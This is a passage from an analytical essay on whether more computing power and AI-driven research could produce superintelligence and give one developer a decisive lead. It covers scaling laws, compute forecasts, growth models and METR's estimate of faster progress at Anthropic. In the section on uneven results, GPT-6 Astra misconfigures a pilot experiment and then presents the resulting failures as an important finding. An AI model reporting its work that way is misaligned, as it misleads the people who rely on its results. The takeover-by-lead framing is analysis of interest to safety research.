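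Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to each other. The programmers kept to their own parts of the code. Teams tested the finished program less often than single agents, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix it when they noticed. Across the models, single agents caught about 24 percentage points more cases than teams, but the gap shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for these three behaviors. The explanation worked less well for the news task.

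Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was having the manager write down the safety requirements and making one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change any part of the program. These results concern the balance between safety and cost rather than ability, and they come from one company's models. Still, they show that a population can behave quite differently from its members, so many copies of a well-behaved system may not behave well together.

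Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people and share something scarce. They compared teams, in which each person had a separate agent and the agents could communicate, with a single coordinator that served everyone. The table gives results for two of the five models:

| What the users shared | Measure | Claude Opus 5: team / coordinator | Claude Sonnet 5: team / coordinator |
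|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 30% / 64% | 12% / 32% |
| A deadline for adding code to a project | Share of the best possible value | 81% / 92% | 78% / 93% |
| A clinic's calendar | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 71% / 84% | 65% / 74% |

In a fourth setting, where users shared a group order or booking, the coordinator honored a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

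Larger teams had a problem with the computing budget because most of their agents never did anything. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5, so the average number of active agents fell from about 2.6 to 1.6. For GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, the share fell from 82% to 25%, so twelve more agents added less than one active agent on average.

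Paliskara and colleagues could often fix the teams' problems. Adding a leader told to put the most valuable jobs first made the Claude teams better than the coordinator with four or eight users, but not with sixteen. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, well above the coordinator. With group orders, the request was nearly always sent to the agent placing the order, but that agent often checked out before receiving it. When checkout was blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the Opus 5 teams' failed attempts succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers simply reran them.

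None of this sets a limit on what a population can do. A single agent could have handled each request, so a team had little advantage, and its members served people with competing wishes. The copies in a collective superintelligence could all share a goal and work on problems too large for any one of them, as the agents in the Navier–Stokes effort did. But the fixes differed between settings, and a leader was enough for eight agents but not for sixteen. Somebody would have to find a way to organize 300,000 agents, which more computing power doesn't provide even though it makes running them possible.

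## What added computing power has bought so far

Since 2018, AI developers have given much the same kind of program far more computing power, and the results are the best practical evidence on the first premise. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites New York Times figures showing that training OpenAI's language model GPT-1 took 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations (FLOP) in 2018 and training GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ in 2026, a fifty-millionfold increase. GPT-1 had trouble staying coherent for more than a paragraph, while by 2026 OpenAI's agents had solved the forced Navier–Stokes problem.

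More than half of that increase, in orders of magnitude, came in the first two years. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about 17,000 times as much as GPT-1. GPT-6 Astra took about 3,000 times as much as GPT-3, which is growth of 3.6 times a year since 2020. Our World in Data gives 4.3 times a year for notable models of all kinds since 2010, and Epoch AI gives about 5 times a year for the leading language models since 2020. About half of the notable models have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so some training runs may have been larger than GPT-6 Astra's.

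Over the same years, developers also gathered more data and found better algorithms and better ways of giving their models feedback. The rise in ability therefore doesn't show what computing power would have achieved by itself.

### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to experimental results, to show how a model's error falls as the model and its training data grow. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published one of the best known in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

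L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

- N is the number of parameters, the values that a model adjusts as it learns.
- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.

Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula gives it a loss of

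1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 = 1.937.

With a hundred times more computing power, a developer could make both the model and the data ten times larger. The loss would then be

1.69 + 0.0382 + 0.0856 = 1.814.

The hundredfold increase in computing power raises the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token from 14.4% to 16.3%. Text is partly unpredictable, and the 1.69 represents error that no model can remove. The increase halves the rest of the error, from 0.247 to 0.124, and another hundredfold increase would roughly halve it again.

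The formula predicts only this error. Developers cannot tell from a loss of 1.814 whether a model can prove a theorem or plan an experiment, so they have to test for such abilities after training. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning after the main training and letting a model reason for longer before it answers, two methods behind much of the recent progress.

### A trillion times more computing power

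Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, considered a much larger increase in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), where "OOMs" are orders of magnitude. The essay imagines that researchers in 2020 had the methods of their time but a trillion times more computing power. Starting from GPT-3, that comes to about 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP for one project. Kokotajlo sketched five things they could build:

- **OmegaStar** is an enormous version of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, which learns a wide range of games instead of one.
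- **Amp(GPT-7)** is a giant successor to GPT-3. An evolutionary search looks for ways of combining many uses of the model with ordinary software.
- **Crystal Nights**, which takes its name from a short story by Greg Egan, evolves intelligent creatures in a virtual world.
- **Skunkworks** spends a millionfold increase on more detailed engineering simulations and another millionfold on an evolutionary search for better designs.
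- **Neuromorph** starts from a scan of a human brain and uses a search to fill in whatever the scan leaves out.

Kokotajlo at first thought this much computing power was 90% likely to be enough for a transformative AI, then lowered that to 80% after discussing it with critics. About half of the remaining 20% was for the possibility that tasks with long planning horizons need even more computation. The rest was for the possibility that scaling laws stop holding and for obstacles nobody had thought of.

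One reviewer objected that the essay describes what goes into each design but leaves the reader to imagine the results. For example, Amp's search runs for 50,000 steps. Researchers could have run a smaller version for 1,600 steps on GPT-3's actual budget, and the essay doesn't explain why 1,600 would be too few or 50,000 enough. Kokotajlo agreed that the argument was incomplete. He had left parts out because he lacked time and space and was uneasy about publishing plans for a powerful AI.

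Another critic asked why, if Neuromorph would work, nobody had yet done the same with a nematode worm, which has 302 neurons. Simulating 100 generations of 100 worms, each for a day, at 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which would have cost about three dollars. Kokotajlo replied that worms may be harder to simulate, neuron for neuron, because a worm's genes can specify each of its few neurons separately, while human genes cannot do that for billions. The critic's main worry was that such a project leaves many details unspecified, that most guesses about them produce gibberish, and that searching all the possibilities soon uses up even a huge amount of computing power.

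Crystal Nights is the design closest to the evolutionary reading of the first premise. Its computing budget is about 300,000 times smaller than the 10⁴¹ FLOP Cotra estimates for repeating evolution, so it would work only if people could make evolution much more efficient. Experiments with digital organisms have not shown that people can do this.

Developers have since covered three and a half of the twelve orders of magnitude through GPT-6 Astra's 3,000-fold increase in computing power over GPT-3. Algorithms that improve threefold each year would add another three, for a total of about six and a half. The resulting systems are most like Amp, since they are large language models working inside ordinary software. They are therefore mostly evidence about one of the five designs, and we can't infer from them what the remaining five and a half orders of magnitude would bring.

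### Cotra's forecast after six years

Cotra used this kind of reasoning in her report on biological anchors to make a forecast centered on the 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) compares her assumptions with what happened and concludes that her method held up well but her date is probably about twenty years too late.

The main error was underestimating the growth of effective compute. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in an extended version of her model, expected it to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Physical computing power alone grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, as much as they had expected from hardware, spending and algorithms together. Algorithms became three times as efficient each year, whereas Cotra had assumed a gain of about 30%. On a logarithmic scale, that assumption accounts for roughly three quarters of the error.

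GPT-3 is about twelve orders of magnitude below Cotra's middle estimates. Growth of 3.6 times a year closes that gap in 22 years, and growth of 10.7 times a year closes it in less than 12. John Crox reviewed Davidson's model in 2025, and when he put the measured growth rates into it, the predicted date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra's estimate of how fast algorithms improve rested mainly on a study of six image classifiers. The best one from 2019 could match AlexNet, from 2012, with 44 times less computation, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra lowered that rate because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on something nobody has built yet. Later research found that algorithms improve up to ten times faster on some tasks than on others. Matching AlexNet was an easy task with little left to gain, while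 the most advanced models still had a lot of room for improvement. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her model.

Yudkowsky was one of two critics who doubted the forecast from the start. He distrusted its anchors and expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander finds no such shift as of 2026, though models did begin to improve faster around 2024, when developers let them reason for longer. Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would probably arrive before 2050, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because people got tired of waiting and found something else. That prediction looks right so far because of progress in deep learning.

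Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, argued that the model was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law, the steady fall in the price of computation, would continue. This objection mattered less than expected, because AI has advanced so quickly that the long-run future of Moore's law hardly affects the forecast. Nostalgebraist also mentioned in passing that the whole forecast for algorithms depended on one paper about image classifiers, and this was the assumption that failed.

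The check covers how fast effective compute grew, but not how much of it AGI requires. Models can now do tasks lasting a few seconds without having become transformative, which rules out one of the proposed requirements, that this ability would be enough. The evolution anchor remains untested. Alexander gives it as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, but Cotra's figure is 10⁴¹. Alexander reports that the forecast would barely change if it used only the anchor based on a human brain that plans hours to days ahead. Even so, the 2030 date combines measured growth with a guess about how much compute AGI requires.

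### Paying for ideas with computing power

Measured in orders of magnitude, a little over half of the growth in effective compute came from physical computing power, and the rest came from better algorithms. Those algorithms depended on computing power as well as human ingenuity, because researchers need a lot of computing power to find out which ideas work.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated what share of three companies' spending on computing for research and development went into the final training of released models. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Final training may account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because experiments often leave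 chips idle.

If computing power had stopped growing in 2020, algorithms would probably have improved more slowly. Ideas also spread easily once somebody has found them. A company that knows what worked elsewhere can skip many of the failed experiments and achieve more with the same computing power.

A larger training run without the right ideas may not produce a much better model. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, learned from more data in its main training than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. GPT-5 took less training computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had found that additional training after the main run was a better use of its resources. That saving lasted one generation. OpenAI returned to larger runs with GPT-6, as Epoch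 AI had expected, and combined them with the new method.

### Whether a cheaper method gets there first

GPT-6 Astra's training took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the highest estimate for any model. Cotra estimates that repeating evolution would take about 10⁴¹ FLOP, roughly 10¹⁴ times as much. All the AI chips running at the end of 2025 would need about 100 billion years at peak speed to do that much computation.

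| Growth in the largest training run | Years from 2026 until a run reaches 10⁴¹ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 5 times a year (leading language models since 2020) | 20 |
| 4.3 times a year (notable models since 2010) | 22 |
| 3.6 times a year (GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra) | 25 |
| 1.5 times a year (cheaper hardware only) | 80 |

The first three rates cannot last that long. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, and expects them to reach about nine months around 2027, after which extending them is no longer worthwhile. Spending has a limit too. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If a run like GPT-6 Astra's costs a billion dollars, the world's yearly output is only about 100,000 times that. Even if humanity spent all of that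 output on a single run, the remaining nine orders of magnitude would have to come from cheaper computation. At an improvement of 1.5 times a year, that would take about 50 years.

If Cotra's middle estimates are roughly right, about five and a half of the twelve orders of magnitude remain for machine learning, and effective compute would cover them by about 2032 at its recent rate of growth. Human-level AI would then arrive decades before anyone could repeat evolution. Superintelligence probably would too, unless it took decades to develop from human-level AI.

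This is the cheaper-route argument, which supports the overtaking reading of the first premise and doesn't depend much on the exact figures. Kokotajlo's reviewer disliked the five designs, but thought the essay's most valuable lesson was that people who estimate how much computing power a method needs should also ask what else anyone could do with that much. A civilization that could perform 10⁴¹ FLOP could train a model using a hundred trillion times as much computation as the largest known today, so breeding simulated worms probably wouldn't be the best use of those resources.

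The argument fails if machine learning stops improving before it reaches superintelligence. Kokotajlo put the chance that scaling laws would level off at perhaps 20%, and pointed out that an earlier type of neural network had arguably leveled off. Developers might then find another efficient method, or they might have to rely on evolution and wait half a century or more.

The argument is also much weaker when the population consists of human-level minds. If the world's stock of AI chips kept tripling, it could run eight billion such minds, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, within about five years. The hardware could therefore be ready at about the same time as the first human-level AI, which is also the most likely source of the minds. So on the collective reading, superintelligence would not come long before population-scale simulation.

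### Uneven results

The extra computing power has not raised all abilities equally. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. It scored 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

The unevenness is greater outside such tests. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it.

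The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgment. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style. But it had become so reliable at basic charts that Epoch AI dropped that task from the study and now partly automates it.

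*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. Again, none met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's index.

An organization of 300,000 agents would depend heavily on judgment and well-planned experiments, which are harder to check than a proof. But the sample is small, since it comes from one research institute with its own standards. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer, but still well behind people in some parts of it.

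Games show a similar contrast. Within six months in 2026, the best models went from struggling with the video game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of their runs at its basic difficulty. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models had trouble learning from their own experience of a complex board game. Developers can evidently make each new model a better player, but a model that improves only when its developers update it is less useful in a job where it meets problems nobody prepared it for.

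### What is left of "sufficient"

According to the scaling law, computing power cannot fully make up for a lack of data. With unlimited computing power but only Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.853 (1.69 + 0.163). A hundredfold increase in computing power achieves a lower loss, 1.814, when the data grow as well. A trillionfold increase, divided equally between model and data, would require 1.4 × 10¹⁸ tokens, far more text than the web contains.

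Developers can get around this by having models produce data. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the model learns from the attempts that succeeded. This turns computing power into data, but only where there is a reliable check. Mathematics and programming have many such checks. Nobody has an equally good automatic check for whether a research project is worth doing, which probably explains much of the unevenness. Avida had the same difficulty in a simpler form when the experimenters left out the rewards for intermediate steps.

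More computing power has therefore been enough for steady improvement where developers already had a method that scales and a test of success. This claim is much weaker than the first premise, because a superintelligence has to outperform experts in virtually all fields, including those where success is hard to define. The premise would become more plausible if AI systems could devise the missing methods and tests themselves, because more computing power would then produce those too.

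## Growth models: whether a small lead becomes a large one

AI systems that devised better methods and tests would be doing AI research, and each improvement would make them better at it. The second premise relies on this feedback loop, which I. J. Good described in 1965. Several companies now build systems of similar ability, so the first superintelligence can decide the future only if its owner gets far ahead of the others or if a small lead is enough. Whether the leader gets far ahead depends on the shape of the growth curve and on whether the followers are on the same curve.

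### A three-month lead

Suppose two companies improve in exactly the same way, but one is three months ahead. Under exponential growth, capability multiplies by the same factor every year. If the factor is ten, the leader is always 10^(3/12), or about 1.8, times as capable as the follower. Recent growth has been close to tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues use that factor for effective compute, and *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about measurements by the evaluation nonprofit METR, gives about the same rate for the length of the tasks AI models can complete.

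Under hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself keeps rising, and the formula reaches infinity on a fixed date. Let the leader's capability after t months be 1/(12 − t) and the follower's 1/(15 − t). The table shows how many times as capable the leader is:

| Month | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 11 | 1.8 | 4 |
| 11.9 | 1.8 | 31 |

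For the first eight months, the lead under hyperbolic growth is the smaller of the two. Nearly all of its increase comes in the last few weeks.

No real quantity reaches infinity, so growth has to level off. If growth stops when the leader is k times as capable as at the start, the leader's capability peaks at 1 + k/4 times the follower's. A tenfold rise gives a peak of 3.5, and a thousandfold rise gives 251. The follower reaches the same ceiling three months later, ending the lead. So even in an explosion, the leader has about three months to use its advantage. Whether that is long enough to take control depends on strategy.

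If growth is slower than exponential, a relative lead shrinks even if capability has no ceiling. For example, if two companies gain the same amount of capability every month, one with twelve months of work is 1.33 times as capable as one with nine. Four years later, it is only 1.05 times as capable.

The example leaves out copying. A follower can read the leader's papers, hire its staff and study its products, all of which shorten the lead. Copying is harder when the leader keeps its best systems to itself.

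### The returns parameter

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organization Forethought, examines which growth curve to expect if AI took over AI research. It assumes that AI can do every research task at a leading AI company and that the amount of hardware stays fixed. The company could soon run the equivalent of millions of top researchers on its training hardware. A software intelligence explosion occurs if their work then speeds up without any new chips.

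Better software speeds up research by giving the company more researchers, but progress slows as the easy discoveries run out. The returns parameter, r, compares these two effects. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software "doubles" when the same hardware can do twice as much intellectual work, either because the AI uses less computation per task or because it is more capable.

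Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. The AI workforce has also doubled, so the time required is multiplied by 2^(1/r) ÷ 2. If r is above one, this factor is below one and each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is exactly one, growth is exponential. If r is below one, progress continues but slows, which Forethought calls a fizzle.

A toy model begins with one AI that writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough for the first doubling. The number of papers required then either triples each time or rises by half:

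| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers triple: time taken | Papers rise by half: time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |

Discoveries get harder in both the first case, where r is about 0.6, and the second, where r is about 1.7. In the second case, the first doubling takes 2 months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before. All the doublings together therefore take 2 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 8 months, at which point the formula gives infinite progress.

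Progress can still be fast in a fizzle. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the five doublings produce roughly a thirtyfold improvement in ten months. If r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the formula reaches infinity after about 81 days.

In this model, a lead becomes even larger than the table of ratios above shows. Capability grows as 1/(T − t) raised to the power r/(r − 1), where T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. With r = 2 the power is 2, so one month before the leader's T, a company three months ahead would be 16 times as capable as its rival, rather than 4 times.

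### Estimates of the returns

Forethought took most of its estimates of r from Epoch AI, which compared the growth in software efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimization) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by data needed | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |

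Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant field to leading AI systems, but the plausible range for that field runs from 0.8 to 2.4. The final estimate depends as much on Forethought's adjustments as on the data. Forethought first raises its estimate to between 1 and 4, because the studies measure efficiency and leave out most gains in ability, as well as improvements made after the main training. It then lowers the estimate to between 0.5 and 2, because the studies cover years when hardware was growing.

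The critical value, one, is well inside the final range. Forethought thinks an explosion is reasonably likely but says nobody can be confident either way. Its adjustments are guesses of up to a factor of two each, and one such guess is enough to change the predicted outcome from an explosion to no explosion.

The value of r must also fall to zero eventually, because there must be a limit to what a fixed amount of hardware can do. Forethought sees no reason for that limit to lie just above human ability. It expects the first systems that automate AI research to need far more computation to train than a human brain performs while growing up, which would leave plenty of room for better software.

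### Fixed hardware and training time

Denain and Wu's estimates suggest that past improvements in algorithms depended partly on growing computing power. If the supply of chips stopped growing, millions of AI researchers might spend much of their time waiting to run experiments.

Forethought replies that better algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation. AI researchers could check every experiment for mistakes beforehand, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and concentrate on better prompts and surrounding software, which need little computation. But these replies don't solve a problem that Forethought also points out, which is that researchers used to find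 new easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware and would no longer do so if hardware stayed fixed.

Automating only part of research also limits how much it can speed up. In a forum discussion of a model by Kwa, a researcher at METR, one commenter considers researchers who spend half their time coding and need coding and other work in fixed proportions for every result. Even if coding became instant, their output would at most double. This is another example of Amdahl's law, and it explains how AI can write most of a company's code without making its research several times faster.

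Training a leading model also takes months. If each generation can design only a slightly better successor, training time limits how fast AI can improve. Forethought answers that efficiency gains can shorten the runs. With a thirtyfold gain, developers could make the system effectively ten times larger and still train it in a third of the time, so a two-month run would take about three weeks. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. This depends on runs getting shorter with each generation. If they could not go below a week, for example, each generation would have to improve by more than the last to keep growth accelerating.

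### Whether ideas become too hard to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that these growth assumptions are far stronger than the evidence supports. In Bostrom's 2014 hyperbolic model, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, which a period of fast growth doesn't provide. For example, world population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and under a well-known 1960 model it would reach infinity in 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

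Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by over 60%, but growth in crop yields dropped by 15%. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and only an enormous increase in research effort kept Moore's law going.

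The semiconductor figures fit an explosion quite well. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21 times in that period, while research effort grew eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. That makes r about five, close to Forethought's own estimates for hardware. Ideas can therefore get much harder to find while r stays far above one. Chip progress did not explode, because better chips did not add chip designers to the workforce the way better AI software would add AI researchers.

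Drug discovery is a better example for Thorstad, and AI research could come to resemble it once the easy gains are gone. The point about population is also valid. An r of 1.4 for today's software is weak evidence about what r will be after another thousandfold improvement, and a leader pulls far ahead only if the acceleration lasts.

### Whether better AI research means better everything

A leader could pull ahead in AI research but in little else. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that AI becomes good at what it can practice, and that a data center full of AI researchers would have few real problems to practice on. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In Reed's view, isolated AI researchers would raise scores on their own tests and mistake this for general ability.

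The internet contains the actual code that programmers write, but for most other jobs it has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games. An AI that learned ten times as much from each example would gain nothing where there are no examples. Reed says simulation would not help either, because some of the necessary information, such as what customers will want, does not exist until somebody offers them a product.

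Reed mostly cites the uneven abilities of current models. For example, one finding is that a project's human maintainers would reject almost half of the code that automatic graders accept. The unevenness is real, but it doesn't show that a much better learner would need years of practice in every field, since people learn new jobs from limited experience. Reed replies that researchers could not develop such a learner without a varied set of real problems to test it on. This may be true, but AI companies already have many customers and are not cut off from the world in the way Reed assumes.

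If Reed is right, superintelligence is still possible, but it arrives through years of use in the economy, where rivals and governments can watch. The leader might gain from this, since the company with the most customers collects the most experience, but that feedback loop would be slower than the one in Forethought's model.

### How much faster a smarter researcher is

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, used a simulation to estimate how much intelligence speeds up discovery. A simulated researcher tests hypotheses one at a time, and each test takes a fixed amount of time. Intelligence, β, is the probability of picking the best available hypothesis. Otherwise the researcher picks at random. If a share f of the hypotheses would lead to progress, the chance of success at each step is

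β + (1 − β) × f.

Luuk compared a superintelligent researcher (β = 0.9) with a regular one (β = 0.1). If half the hypotheses are good, their chances are 0.95 and 0.55, so the superintelligent researcher is only 1.7 times as fast. If one in a hundred is good, the superintelligent researcher is 8.3 times as fast. The advantage can never exceed a factor of 9 (0.9 ÷ 0.1).

The full simulations gave similar results. When the only useless hypotheses in the pool were those that happened not to help at the time, the superintelligent researcher finished 1.8 times as fast as the regular one. When three quarters of the pool was useless, it finished 7.5 times as fast. Its own time rose only from 12 steps to 13, and the ratio grew because the regular researcher wasted so much time. Slow tests held back even a researcher who always chose perfectly, who needed 9.4 units of time with fast digital tests and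 902 with physical tests that took a hundred times as long.

The upper limit of nine comes from the definition of intelligence, not from data. Using a weaker baseline raises it to a hundred or a thousand, but in this model even a mind that always chose perfectly would be no more than ten times as fast as a regular researcher. Luuk also leaves out competition between developers and the way one result builds on another, and says that the simulation does not describe real AI systems. It is most useful as a reminder that better choices don't make tests run faster. This matters less for AI research, where most tests run on computers, than for a leader who wants new weapons or medicines. A software explosion could therefore happen quickly and still take much longer to change the physical world.

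### Measurements inside the companies

The best evidence on whether the feedback loop has started comes from inside Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

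- METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.
- On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- The factor falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers.
- METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it.

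Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analyzing the tests give values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, so the automated research company in Forethought's model did not exist.

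Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Anthropic had been more cautious in public. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report. Another METR publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), warns that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

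In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. But in an interview that The News International published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

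The two statements may not conflict. Kavukcuoglu meant AI that helps build its successors, which can contribute to progress without making it faster than before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the same term only for AI that designs its successor without human help, and says the company has not reached that point. An interview is also weaker evidence than an internal index, though a lot could have changed in the weeks between them.

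### How far apart the forecasts are

METR's findings surprised people who follow the field closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Several forecasters then moved their dates forward:

- Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculated that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration gives superintelligence within a year (Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).
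- Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect an AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50% chance before 2029.
- The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

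In a debate that Patel published on November 27, the researcher Ege Erdil remained far more skeptical. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

These forecasts are for different events, so part of the spread comes from definitions. They are also not independent, because several use the same METR estimate.

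### Which curve fits

A simple calculation shows why the estimate moved forecasts so much. On the hyperbolic curve 1/(T − t), the growth rate at any moment is one divided by the time left. If growth is now m times as fast as a year ago, the time left is 1/(m − 1) years:

| Growth rate compared with a year ago | Time until the formula reaches infinity |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 10 years |
| 1.4 times | 2.5 years |
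| 2 times | 1 year |
| 3 times | 6 months |

METR's analyses cover nearly this whole range. The calculation also assumes that growth is hyperbolic, which is the point in dispute. A single doubling of the growth rate could be the start of an explosion, or it could be an exponential curve that became steeper once, perhaps because coding agents began to work well. Telling them apart requires measuring the rate again. If the factor of 2 is right and the curve is hyperbolic, the growth rate should double again by about April 2027, whereas on a steeper exponential it would stay constant.

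The data therefore favor growth that is at least exponential, with a recent acceleration at one company, but do not yet favor hyperbolic growth. That acceleration could still matter for the second premise without an explosion. Suppose one company's capability grew a hundredfold a year, twice as fast on a logarithmic scale as a rival's tenfold. A three-month lead would become a fifteen-month lead within a year, and the ratio of their capabilities would rise from 1.8 to 18. If Anthropic has sped up and Google DeepMind has not, their capabilities may already be growing at different rates.

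Released models showed no such gap in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the top than any Google model had been since February. The best open-weight model, which anyone can download, trailed by six or seven months in cybersecurity. But companies keep some of their strongest models to themselves, so a lead could widen for a while before outsiders saw it.

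## Strategy, history and the present race: whether the leader can settle the outcome

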